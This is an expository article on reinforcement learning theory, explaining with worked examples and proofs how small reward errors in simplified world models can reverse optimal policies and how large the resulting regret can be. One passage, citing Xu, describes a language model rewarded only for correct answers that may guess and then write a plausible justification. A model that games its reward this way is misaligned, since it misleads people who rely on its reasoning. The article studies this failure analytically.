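# How small reward errors in simplified environment models change the optimal policy

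## Rewards, policies and simplified models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting in an environment over many steps. An agent is any system that picks actions, such as a robot or a program that plays a game. It receives a number, called the reward, for each action, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Many agents plan by using a model of the environment to predict the total reward from each course of action, then choosing the course with the highest total. The model is nearly always simpler than the environment, so its rewards tend to be slightly wrong. These errors often do no harm. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe the best behaviour as a piecewise continuous function of the reward. For most rewards, a small change alters the best behaviour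 slightly or not at all, but at scattered points it alters the behaviour abruptly. They present this as an observation, with a small example but no general proof. If the true and approximate rewards lie on opposite sides of such a point, the agent's plan can be entirely different from the best one, and it may perform nearly as well or very badly.

### A two-state example

The usual mathematical description of these problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A very small one is enough to introduce its parts.

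An agent starts in state A, where it has two actions, stay and move. Staying gives a reward of 1.00 and leaves the agent in A. Moving gives a reward of 0.99 and takes the agent to state B, where its only action also gives 0.99 and keeps it there.

A and B are the states of this MDP. The transitions are the rules for getting from one state to the next. Here they are certain, but in general an MDP has a probability for every possible next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action.

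The last ingredient is the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends and gives more weight to early rewards. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.99, that probability is 1 in 100, so the interaction lasts about 100 steps on average. This expected length, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The cut-off is gradual, since a reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

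A reward of r at every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − γ) after discounting. Staying in A forever is therefore worth 1.00/0.01 = 100, and moving to B is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99.

A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. If the agent behaves optimally after the first step, the two actions in A have these values:

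- stay: 1.00 + 0.99 × 100 = 100
- move: 0.99 + 0.99 × 99 = 99

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In each state, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest action value, which in state A is staying. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and in A it is 1. Only the order of the action values determines the policy, so staying would still be optimal if moving were worth 3.

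### Why agents plan in simplified models

When the transitions and rewards are known and the states fit in a table, dynamic programming finds the optimal policy exactly. It computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Usually neither condition holds. An agent seldom knows the transitions in advance, and there are often too many states for a table. Even backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions. If the agent sees only part of the environment's state, it must also account for its uncertainty about the rest when planning, a computation that *Reinforcement Learning* describes as "wildly intractable".

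The agent plans in a world model, which approximates how the environment moves from state to state and often includes a learned reward. The model doesn't have to be a faithful copy of the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) compares a world model to a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures what matters for the forecast and leaves out the rest. What the model should include depends on the predictions and decisions it will be used for.

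People seem to plan this way too. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 participants to steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. They proposed that people plan with only some of the obstacles in mind, chosen so that the plan works well in the real maze while the number of obstacles stays low. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the theory predicted the ratings. Because these ratings are indirect evidence of what went into the plan, the researchers also tested recall in further experiments and found a similar result.

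An agent with no explicit planner may still have this problem. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent which performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. The proof covers environments that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observed and stochastic environments, and to somewhat less general agents. Both results are about transitions. The goals are inputs to the proofs, so the results don't show whether a reward that the agent has learned or compressed is accurate.

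Two ways of simplifying a model matter most in what follows.

The first is state abstraction, which merges several states of the environment into one state of the model. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) calls the resulting groups "blocks", and a policy that depends only on the block has to treat every state in it alike. Merging is exact when the states in a block have the same rewards and the same chances of leading to every other block. When their rewards differ, the model's single reward for the block is wrong for at least some of them. If a model merges A with a state whose reward is 0.988 and averages the two, A's reward drops from 1.00 to 0.994. Coarser merging allows larger errors, and *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a bound on the reward error that shrinks as the number of abstract states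 grows.

A reduced-rank model keeps the states distinct but describes them using fewer features than there are states. Ingebrand and colleagues use a closely related method. They write each reward function as a weighted sum of learned basis functions, so that a short list of weights represents the whole function. If no weighted sum reproduces the reward exactly, the difference between the reward and its approximation is an error in the model's reward.

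### Proxy error and policy error

Compression is one source of wrong rewards, and the difficulty of specifying them is another. The right reward in chess is easy to write down, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that accurate specification is difficult and may be impossible in more complex settings. Whatever the source, the agent optimises an approximate reward instead of the true one, and we then need to distinguish two kinds of error.

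Proxy error is the distance between the approximate and the true reward. It can mean the largest error over all states and actions or an average over some of them, and the two can differ greatly. A learned reward may be accurate on average over the states in its training data but badly wrong in a state that the agent reaches only after it starts optimising.

Policy error is what goes wrong in behaviour when an agent optimises the approximate reward. There are two ways to measure it:

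- Disagreement is how often the policy chosen under the approximation acts differently from the true optimal policy.
- Regret is the true return lost by following the policy that is optimal under the approximation.

The regret of a policy computed in a simplified model has to be measured in the true environment. Ho and colleagues make the same separation between computing a plan and using it. In their example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across the living room, using a mental picture that includes the table but leaves out what happens on hitting the couch. The plan works in that picture, but in the actual room the person stumbles over the couch. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) assigns each original state the action that is optimal for its block of merged states, then evaluates the resulting policy in the original MDP.

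In the two-state example, a slightly wrong reward function might lower A's reward by 0.006 and raise B's by 0.006, including the reward for the move itself. The transitions stay the same.

| | Reward per step, staying in A | Value of staying | Reward per step, moving to B | Value of moving | Optimal action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.000 | 100 | 0.990 | 99 | stay |
| Approximate reward | 0.994 | 99.4 | 0.996 | 99.6 | move |

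The largest proxy error is 0.006, well under 1% of either reward. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, it shifts each value by 0.6. The two shifts go in opposite directions, so they turn an action gap of 1 into a gap of 0.2 in favor of the other action, which reverses the optimal policy. The two policies take different actions in A, the only state where the agent has a choice, so the disagreement is total.

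An agent that moves to B collects a true return of 99 instead of the possible 100, so its regret is 1. When only the rewards are wrong, a general bound limits regret to twice the largest error times the effective horizon. That limit is 1.2 here, so the loss is close to the most that an error of this size allows.

The opposite signs of the two errors matter. If both rewards went up by 0.006, the largest proxy error would be the same, but the agent would still stay in A. It would stay even if both went up by 5, because in a process that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount. A large proxy error can therefore leave the policy unchanged, while a much smaller one can reverse it.

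Terminology varies, which could cause confusion. *Model approximation* (2024), a set of lecture notes that works with costs instead of rewards, uses "policy error" to mean the error in the value of a fixed policy, "value error" to mean the error in the optimal value, and "model approximation error" to mean the loss defined above as regret. These three numbers differ in the two-state example. The approximate model gives staying a value of 99.4 when the true value is 100, so the policy error is 0.6. It gives an optimal value of 99.6 in A, so the value error is 0.4. The regret is 1, so comparing only the predicted and true optimal values would understate the loss by more than half.

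In the two-state example, the reversal loses little reward because the two options were nearly equally good. Van Roy gives a three-state example with a very different outcome. The agent receives a reward of 0 in a common state, −1 per step in an intermediate goal, and a large reward M in a final goal. It can reach the final goal only through the intermediate one. After each success it returns to the common state, which it leaves with only a small probability at each step. Van Roy scores policies by their average reward per step, without a discount.

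If M = 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100, the best policy is to keep moving. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or roughly 0.97 a step. Suppose the approximate reward is correct except at the intermediate goal, where it is M/20 = 5 instead of −1. This is a natural mistake, because the intermediate goal is valuable as a means of reaching the final one, and whoever writes or learns the reward may credit it with some of that value. Under the approximate reward, stopping at the intermediate goal earns 5 a step, compared with about 1 for going round. An agent that optimizes this reward therefore stops there and gets a true reward of −1 a step forever, which is the worst any policy can do.

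The error is larger than in the two-state example, about 6% of the range of the rewards, and it turns a penalty into a reward. It affects only one of the three states, the intermediate goal, and the two policies differ only there. How often they disagree depends on which policy the agent follows. An agent on the best policy passes through the intermediate goal about once in 102 steps, so the policies disagree on about 1% of its steps. The misled agent spends nearly all its time there, so they disagree on nearly all of its steps. The regret is as large as it can be, but this cannot be inferred from either figure, just as the small regret in the earlier comparison could not be inferred from the total disagreement between A and B.

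Two separate questions remain. When does a small error in the reward change the optimal policy? And when does that change significantly worsen performance under the true reward?

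## Proofs that the optimal policy can jump

A reward function determines an optimal policy in two steps. Together with the transitions, it fixes the value of every action, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses these steps separately. The paper is about language models trained by reinforcement learning, but its theorems apply to MDPs in general. In the first step, a small reward error always changes the action values only slightly. The optimal policy can jump in the second step, because a slight change in two nearly equal values can reverse their order.

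### Values change gradually

Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over the possible next states.

Suppose two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, and let D be the largest difference between the action values they produce. The immediate rewards contribute at most ε to D. The rest comes from the maximum in the next state. If no number in a list changes by more than D, the largest number in the list can't change by more than D either, and the discount multiplies this by γ. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to

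D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

The largest error in the values is therefore at most the largest error in the reward times the effective horizon. In the two-state example, each value shifts by 0.6, which equals this limit.

The step about the largest number in the list also shows why the optimal policy can jump. Small reward errors change the maximum only slightly, even when a different action attains it, so the best action can change while the best value stays almost the same.

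### The set of best actions can shrink suddenly

In 1959, Claude Berge proved a general result, now known as the maximum theorem, about maximising a quantity that depends continuously on a parameter. Under mild conditions, the maximum value also changes continuously with the parameter, but the set of choices that attain it may not. An arbitrarily small change in the parameter can remove choices from the set, but it cannot add a choice that was clearly worse than the best.

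Xu applies the theorem with the reward as the parameter. The proof takes a sequence of rewards that converges to a reward R₀, and an action a that is best in a given state under every reward in the sequence. Under each of these rewards, the value of a is at least the value of any other action b. Both values converge to their values under R₀, and limits preserve weak inequalities (≥), so a is also best under R₀.

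Action a can be strictly better than b under every reward function in a sequence that converges to R₀, yet only equal to b under R₀ itself. If two actions tie for best under R₀, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards can leave only one of them optimal.

A version of the two-state example with a tie shows both halves. If every reward is 1.00, staying in A and moving to B are both worth 100, so both are in the set of best actions. Moving drops out of the set if the reward in B falls by any amount, and staying drops out if it rises. If A also had a third action worth 90, no tiny change in the rewards could make it best.

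Xu's theorem requires the sets of states and actions to be compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges) and the rewards and transitions to be continuous. These conditions always hold when the sets are finite. They therefore hold for text generation with a length limit, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

### Xu's construction

The maximum theorem allows the optimal policy to jump but doesn't prove that it does. Proving a jump requires a reward close to the original that produces a different optimal policy. Changing the reward directly is awkward, because a change in one place affects values elsewhere. Xu instead changes a value first and then finds the reward that produces it.

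The starting point is a reward R₀ under which two actions, a₁ and a₂, tie for best in some state, and the policy takes a₁. Xu adds a small amount ε to the value of a₂ in that state and leaves the values of the other tied actions alone. The action a₂ is now strictly best. To find the matching reward, one solves the Bellman equation for R:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Every set of action values is optimal for exactly one reward function, which this formula gives. The formula's first term changes by at most ε and its second by at most γε, so the new reward differs from R₀ by at most (1 + γ)ε. This bound shrinks to zero with ε, but the optimal policy takes a₂ for every positive ε and a₁ when ε is zero, so the policy is discontinuous at R₀.

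In the tied version of the two-state example, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the construction gives these numbers:

| Action | Reward at the tie | Value at the tie | New reward | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1.0000 | 100.00 | 0.9901 | 100.00 |
| Move from A to B | 1.0000 | 100.00 | 1.0100 | 100.01 |
| Stay in B | 1.0000 | 100.00 | 1.0000 | 100.00 |

The reward for staying in A has to fall because an agent that stays for one step can still move at the next, so the higher value of moving would otherwise raise the value of staying too.

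The largest change in the table is 0.01, although the limit of (1 + γ)ε allows 0.0199. The limit is always loose in this construction because neither term in the formula can fall. One term is subtracted from the other, so their changes partly cancel and the reward never changes by more than ε.

The result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. If it chooses a₂ at the tie, the same construction with the roles reversed makes it switch to a₁. A policy that gives every tied action the same probability also jumps. Xu measures this jump by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If m actions tie, the distance is (m − 1)/m, however small the change in reward, so it is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

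### When the policy is stable

Xu also proves that the optimal policy is continuous at R₀ if every state has a single best action, both under R₀ and under all rewards sufficiently close to it. For example, a robot that chooses a steering angle may turn the wheel slightly further when the reward changes slightly. An agent with a finite list of actions can't make such small adjustments, so continuity means that its policy doesn't change at all until the error reaches a certain size.

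The limit on value errors gives a safe size. Suppose the reward error is at most ε everywhere. The value of the best action can then fall by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the value of any other action can rise by at most the same amount. Their order is safe if

action gap > 2ε/(1 − γ)

In the original two-state example, the action gap in A is 1 and the effective horizon is 100, so any error below 0.005 leaves the policy unchanged. An error of exactly 0.005 can bring both rewards to 0.995 and create a tie. The example's error of 0.006 reverses the policy. The condition therefore can't be weakened for MDPs in general.

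The general condition may be far too cautious for a particular MDP. Suppose an MDP has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. The action gap is 0.01, because a wrong choice loses 0.01 of reward once and the agent can choose again at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the condition guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same only for errors below 0.00005, but it takes an error of 0.005, a hundred times as much, to reverse the order of the actions. Both actions lead to the same future, so errors in later rewards cancel out, whereas the general condition assumes that they all lower the best action's value relative to the other's.

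The whole policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the condition holds in the state with the smallest action gap. The condition may hold in a thousand states and fail in one where the agent makes an irreversible choice. The formula uses the largest error over all states and actions, so a small average error over the training data doesn't show that the condition holds.

### Rewards as directions, policies as corners

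The same results have a geometric form, which shows all the possible jumps at once. For each state and action, count how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. The list of these numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. The return is then a sum of products, each reward multiplied by its number of visits:

return = Σ visits(s, a) × R(s, a)

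If the policy is fixed, the return is linear in the reward, so doubling a reward doubles its contribution.

In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A and always stays makes 100 discounted visits to "stay in A" and none elsewhere. An agent that moves at once makes 1 visit to "move" and 99 to B. An agent that chooses by coin toss at each step in A makes about 1 visit to each action there and 98 to B. Its visit counts lie on the straight line between those of the other two agents, about 1% of the way from the agent that moves to the agent that stays.

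Any finite MDP behaves similarly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the possible visit frequencies form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Finding an optimal policy means finding a point of the polytope furthest in the direction of the reward. This is a linear programming problem, and at least one corner is always a solution.

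When the reward's direction changes slightly, the furthest corner usually stays the same. At certain directions, two corners and every point on the edge between them are equally far out. As the reward turns past such a direction, the furthest corner switches from one to the other. Karwowski and colleagues draw this for an MDP with two states and two actions, where the polytope is a flat polygon, and describe how the policy "snaps to a different endpoint". The corners may be far apart even when the policies differ in just one state. The policies in the two-state example differ only in state A, but one spends all its time there and the other leaves immediately.

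One can also fix the policy and ask which rewards make it optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe this set in terms of the normal cone at the policy's point in the polytope. A reward R belongs to the cone if, for every other policy's visits d′,

R · (d − d′) ≥ 0

Here d stands for the policy's visits, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The set is a cone because any positive multiple of a reward in it also satisfies the inequalities, as does the sum of any two rewards in it. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the set is still a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous, using costs instead of rewards.

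The cones of a finite MDP cover all possible rewards, and jumps happen at the borders between them. If the reward for moving equals the reward in B, the two-state example has two cones, which can be drawn in a plane with the reward in A on one axis and the reward in B on the other. Staying is optimal on one side of the diagonal, and moving is optimal on the other. The true reward (1.00, 0.99) and the approximate reward (0.994, 0.996) differ by only 0.006 in each coordinate but lie on opposite sides of the diagonal.

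This also proves for finite MDPs that the best behaviour is piecewise continuous in the reward, which Ingebrand and colleagues observed but did not prove in general. In their example, the reward is c times the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so the only jump is at c = 0. With more states there are more borders, but still finitely many, and the optimal visits don't change between them.

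A reward error of a given size can change the optimal policy for any reward within a certain distance of a border, so the affected region has a definite width even though the borders themselves are infinitely thin. A reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing exactly on a border, but people don't draw rewards at random. They often give the same reward to many outcomes, which creates exact ties. Xu argues that ties are common in language generation, where several words can continue a sentence equally well. Ties also occur when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, because every line of reasoning that reaches that answer earns the same reward.

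In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues point out that such a reward can't distinguish a demonstrator's behaviour from any other, since every policy is optimal under it. The cones of rewards for which each policy is optimal all meet at this point, so even a tiny error can determine which policy is optimal.

### Large changes that leave the policy alone

If both rewards in the two-state example rise by 5, the point moves parallel to the border and so stays in the same cone. Other large reward changes can also leave the optimal policy unchanged.

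Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and call it the state's potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward for going from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward preserves the optimal policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. When the discounted shaping terms are added up along a path, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, so the two cancel. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The potential of the last state, T steps away, is multiplied by γᵀ, so it goes to zero as T grows if the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ of the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

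In the two-state example, give A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 50:

- The reward for staying in A is still 1.00.
- The reward for moving becomes 0.99 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.49.
- The reward for each step in B becomes 0.99 + 0.99 × 50 − 50 = 0.49.

Moving now brings an immediate reward about fifty times as high as staying. But the agent then receives 0.50 less than before at every step in B, so the total value of moving is still 50.49 + 0.99 × 49 = 99. Staying is still worth 100, so the optimal policy is the same, even though the largest proxy error is 49.5, more than 8,000 times the error that reversed the policy.

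Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, since it multiplies all the returns equally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that when rewards depend on the next state, they can be redistributed among the possible next states, provided the expected reward of each action stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for reaching either state is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other.

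Potential shaping has limits in practice. If the process stops after a finite time, the final potential doesn't vanish and can favor policies that end in one state over those that end in another. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes a potential that doesn't change over time, while many current systems revise the extra reward during training.

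Shaping also helps to explain why action gaps matter so much. If V(s) is the value of the best action in s, the inverted Bellman equation becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × E[V(s′)] − (V(s) − Q(s, a))

The first two terms are potential shaping, with −V as the potential, and the bracket is the amount by which the action falls short of the best one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a corresponding result for problems with a fixed number of steps. A policy is optimal for a reward exactly when the reward is the sum of a shaping part and a penalty, possibly zero, on the actions the policy doesn't take. If all the penalties are positive, the policy is the only optimal one. The shaping part can be arbitrarily large without changing which policies are optimal. An error in the reward changes which policies are optimal only if it changes which actions have a penalty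 of zero.

Karwowski and colleagues compare rewards by angle, because the plain distance between two rewards is a poor guide to the policy. They first project both rewards onto the directions in which the visit frequencies can vary, which removes potential shaping, and then measure the angle between the results. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. In the two-state example, the true and approximate rewards are only about a third of a degree apart before the projection. But if the agent starts in A, the visit frequencies can vary only by exchanging time in A for time in B, and after the projection the two rewards are 180 degrees apart.

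### Smoothing the choice

One can also avoid jumps by changing what the agent maximises. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. Entropy regularisation pays the agent a bonus at every step, equal to the entropy of its choice times a number α, the temperature. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

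exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where the values Q now include the expected future bonuses.

Suppose an agent has two actions and receives an entropy bonus with temperature 0.1. If the first action is worth 0.01 more than the second, the agent chooses it with probability of about 0.525. If a reward error makes it worth 0.01 less, the probability falls to about 0.475. Without the entropy bonus, the same error would change the probability from 1 to 0.

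Xu proves that this works in general. If the reward changes by at most ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state is at most

ε/(2α(1 − γ))

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.0001 shifts the probabilities by at most 0.05. The shift in the example is almost exactly this large, because an error of 0.0001 can change each value by 0.01. For an error of 0.006, the formula gives a bound of 3, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The policy changes continuously, but it can still change almost completely. At the same temperature, changing the value gap from +1 to −1 lowers the probability of the first action from 0.99995 to 0.00005. A higher temperature makes the change more gradual.

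The drawback of this smoothness is that the agent sometimes chooses actions with a lower estimated value. At temperature 0.1, it chooses an action worth 0.1 less than the only alternative about 27% of the time. The problem grows with the number of actions. If one action is best and a thousand others are each worth 0.5 less, the agent chooses the best action only 13% of the time at the same temperature, because the small probabilities of the others add up. Xu suggests that this could contribute to fabricated content in language models, which have a very large number of possible next tokens, some of them subtly wrong but with nearly optimal values.

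The bonus can also distort the agent's preferences between states. In the tied version of the two-state example, A offers a choice at every step and B offers none, so the agent can receive a bonus only in A. At temperature 0.1, the agent therefore stays in A with a probability of about 0.97 at each step, although the rewards are identical.

The agent never gives up more total reward than it can gain in entropy bonuses. The entropy of a choice among k actions is at most log k, so the bonuses total at most α log k/(1 − γ). With two actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 6.9. Doubling the temperature α halves Xu's limit on the change in policy but doubles the limit on lost reward.

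With regularisation, rescaling the rewards is no longer harmless. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by 10, which brings back most of the abruptness. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), potential shaping still leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the regularised action values in a state by the same amount.

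### Does a jump at a tie matter?

An obvious objection is that an agent loses no return by switching actions at an exact tie, because the two actions are equally good. Just beside the tie, it loses very little. A commenter on the blog post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, argues more generally that optimising an approximation gives a nearly optimal result if the approximation is close to the true objective everywhere. The commenter concludes that the serious failures come from proxies that stop being even approximately correct in some situations.

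Xu replies that the tie may exist only in the reward used for training. Suppose the true reward is the training reward plus a component it omits. Two actions may tie under the training reward while the omitted component favors one of them. Xu considers a policy that is optimal for the training reward and reaches a state where some action is also optimal under that reward but has a higher value under the omitted component than the policy's own behaviour. Xu proves that this policy is strictly worse than optimal for the true reward. Taking that action once leaves the value under the training reward unchanged and raises the value under the omitted component, so the sum of the two rises and the policy can be improved.

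In the tied version of the two-state example, suppose the training reward leaves out an extra 0.5 that the true reward gives for moving and for every step in B. The true return is then 150 for moving and 100 for staying. Under the training reward both return 100, so the direction of a 0.0001 error determines whether the agent's true return is 150 or 100.

Xu's main example is a language model that receives a reward only for correct final answers. The model can reason its way to the answer, or guess it and then write a plausible justification. If both approaches give the right answer, they earn the same training reward, and a minor change in the reward model can decide which one is optimal. This sensitivity can also be useful. A small penalty for length makes the shortest correct solution the only optimal one, and a small bonus for a required format makes only correct answers in that format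 optimal. Xu supports the theory with published results on language models and with perturbation experiments, but the theorems concern exactly optimal policies, which training may never reach.

The reply is correct, but it concerns a different kind of error. In the example with the omitted reward, the tiny error decides which way the agent goes, but the loss of 50 comes from the missing 0.5 per step, so the training reward was never close to the true one. If the approximate reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, it can't omit a reward that large, and the objection holds for exact ties. The objection is weaker when there is no exact tie, because a small error at every step can add up over a long horizon.

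## What a small reward error can cost

Suppose the approximate reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, and the model has the transitions exactly right. An agent that follows the policy that is optimal under the approximation then has a regret of at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

This is the bound that gave a limit of 1.2 in the two-state example.

### The regret bound

The proof starts with a single fixed policy. Each reward the policy collects is wrong by at most ε, and the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the policy's return is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). The same bound holds for the optimal action values.

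The next step compares the truly best policy with the misled one, which is optimal only under the approximate reward:

1. Replacing the true reward with the approximate one lowers the best policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. Under the approximate reward, the misled policy returns at least as much as the best policy.
3. Going back to the true reward lowers the misled policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ).

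In that example, the steps go from 100 down to 99.4, up to 99.6, and down to 99. The rise of 0.2 accounts for the whole difference between the regret of 1 and the limit of 1.2. With an error of 0.005, the two policies can tie, so the value need not rise at the middle step. An agent that breaks the tie by moving loses 1, which equals 2 × 0.005 × 100. Therefore, no limit that multiplies the error and the horizon by a factor smaller than 2 can hold for all MDPs.

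For a fixed discount factor, the upper bound on regret goes to zero as the reward error ε does, so regret can't jump even when the optimal policy does. How small the error must be for a nearly optimal result depends on the horizon and how much reward is available.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can return more than 1/(1 − γ). Regret is then at most a fraction 2ε of that maximum, whatever the discount, so a reward error of 0.01 reduces the return by at most 2% of the maximum. But the best achievable return may be far below the maximum. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can either collect a reward of 1 once, after which all rewards are 0, or wait, which gives a reward of 0, and choose again at the next step. The approximate reward is correct except that it gives 0.011 for each step of waiting. Waiting forever then seems to be worth 1.1, so the agent never collects the 1 and its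 true return is 0, even though the error is only about 1% of the largest reward.

With an effective horizon of 10, the agent would value waiting forever at only 0.11 and would collect the reward at once, so the error would be harmless. Over a long horizon, the same small error is ruinous. Tasks that give a single reward at the end are especially vulnerable, because a small false reward at every step can add up to more than the one true reward.

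Planning a fixed number of steps ahead also limits the accumulation. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study models that represent the environment as a network, for example of software tools that call one another. For an agent that plans H steps ahead, the part of their regret bound due to reward error is

2ε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is about 19ε instead of 200ε. The improvement comes from counting fewer steps, so the comparison leaves out any reward beyond step H.

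### Errors in the transitions

World models usually have errors in their transitions as well as their rewards. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. If δ = 0.01, the model assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong next states for any state and action.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced a result now known as the simulation lemma. They were studying how an agent can explore an unknown environment efficiently, which requires knowing how far to trust a model learned from limited experience. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma says that the true and modelled returns of any fixed policy differ by at most

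ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The first term is the familiar reward-error term. The second contains the square of the effective horizon because a wrong next state can affect every later reward, and the model can make this mistake at every step. A misplaced share δ of the probability may lead to a state whose future is worth 0 instead of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 changes the return by at most 1. According to this formula, a transition error of 0.01 could change it by 99, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

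The formula overestimates the effect of large transition errors. If δ is 0.02, it gives 198, more than any policy can earn. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the problem to the usual proof. That proof adds another share of misplaced probability at every step without limit, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1.

Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and modelled distributions over states. For each state, they take the smaller of the two probabilities and add up the results. The overlap is 1 at the start and keeps at least a share 1 − δ of its size at each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Within the overlap, the two processes are in the same state and differ only in the reward, by at most ε. Outside it, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one process and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences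 gives a new limit on the error in the return:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The following example reaches this limit exactly. In the true environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the model, the reward is 1 − ε, and at each step the agent slips with probability δ into a state where all later rewards are 0. The slips have the same effect as a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and no reward error, they shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50, so the modelled return is about 50 instead of 100.

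| Reward error ε | Transition error δ | Original limit on the error in the return | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

All rows use γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. The two formulas nearly agree for very small errors because the original is the linear approximation of the tight one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training models differently, since a sharper general analysis of the same errors isn't available.

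The three-step argument for regret works for any kind of model error, so regret is at most twice the error in the return, but that can still be a large loss. Suppose an agent has to choose once between two jobs, with γ = 0.99. The first job actually pays 1 per step forever, but in the model it has a 1.1% chance at each step of ending, after which the agent earns nothing. The second job actually pays nothing forever, but in the model it has a 1.1% chance at each step of turning into a permanent job that pays 1. The modelled returns are about 48 for the first job and 52 for the second, so the agent takes the second and earns 0 instead of 100. A reward error of 0.011 per step, the same size as the error in these probabilities, could reduce its return by at most 2.2.

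A transition error does less damage when the possible next states have similar values. The lecture notes *Model approximation* give a regret bound that reflects this. For each state and action, the notes calculate the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, first with the true rewards and transitions and then with the modelled ones, using the model's optimal values both times. Regret is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the two results.

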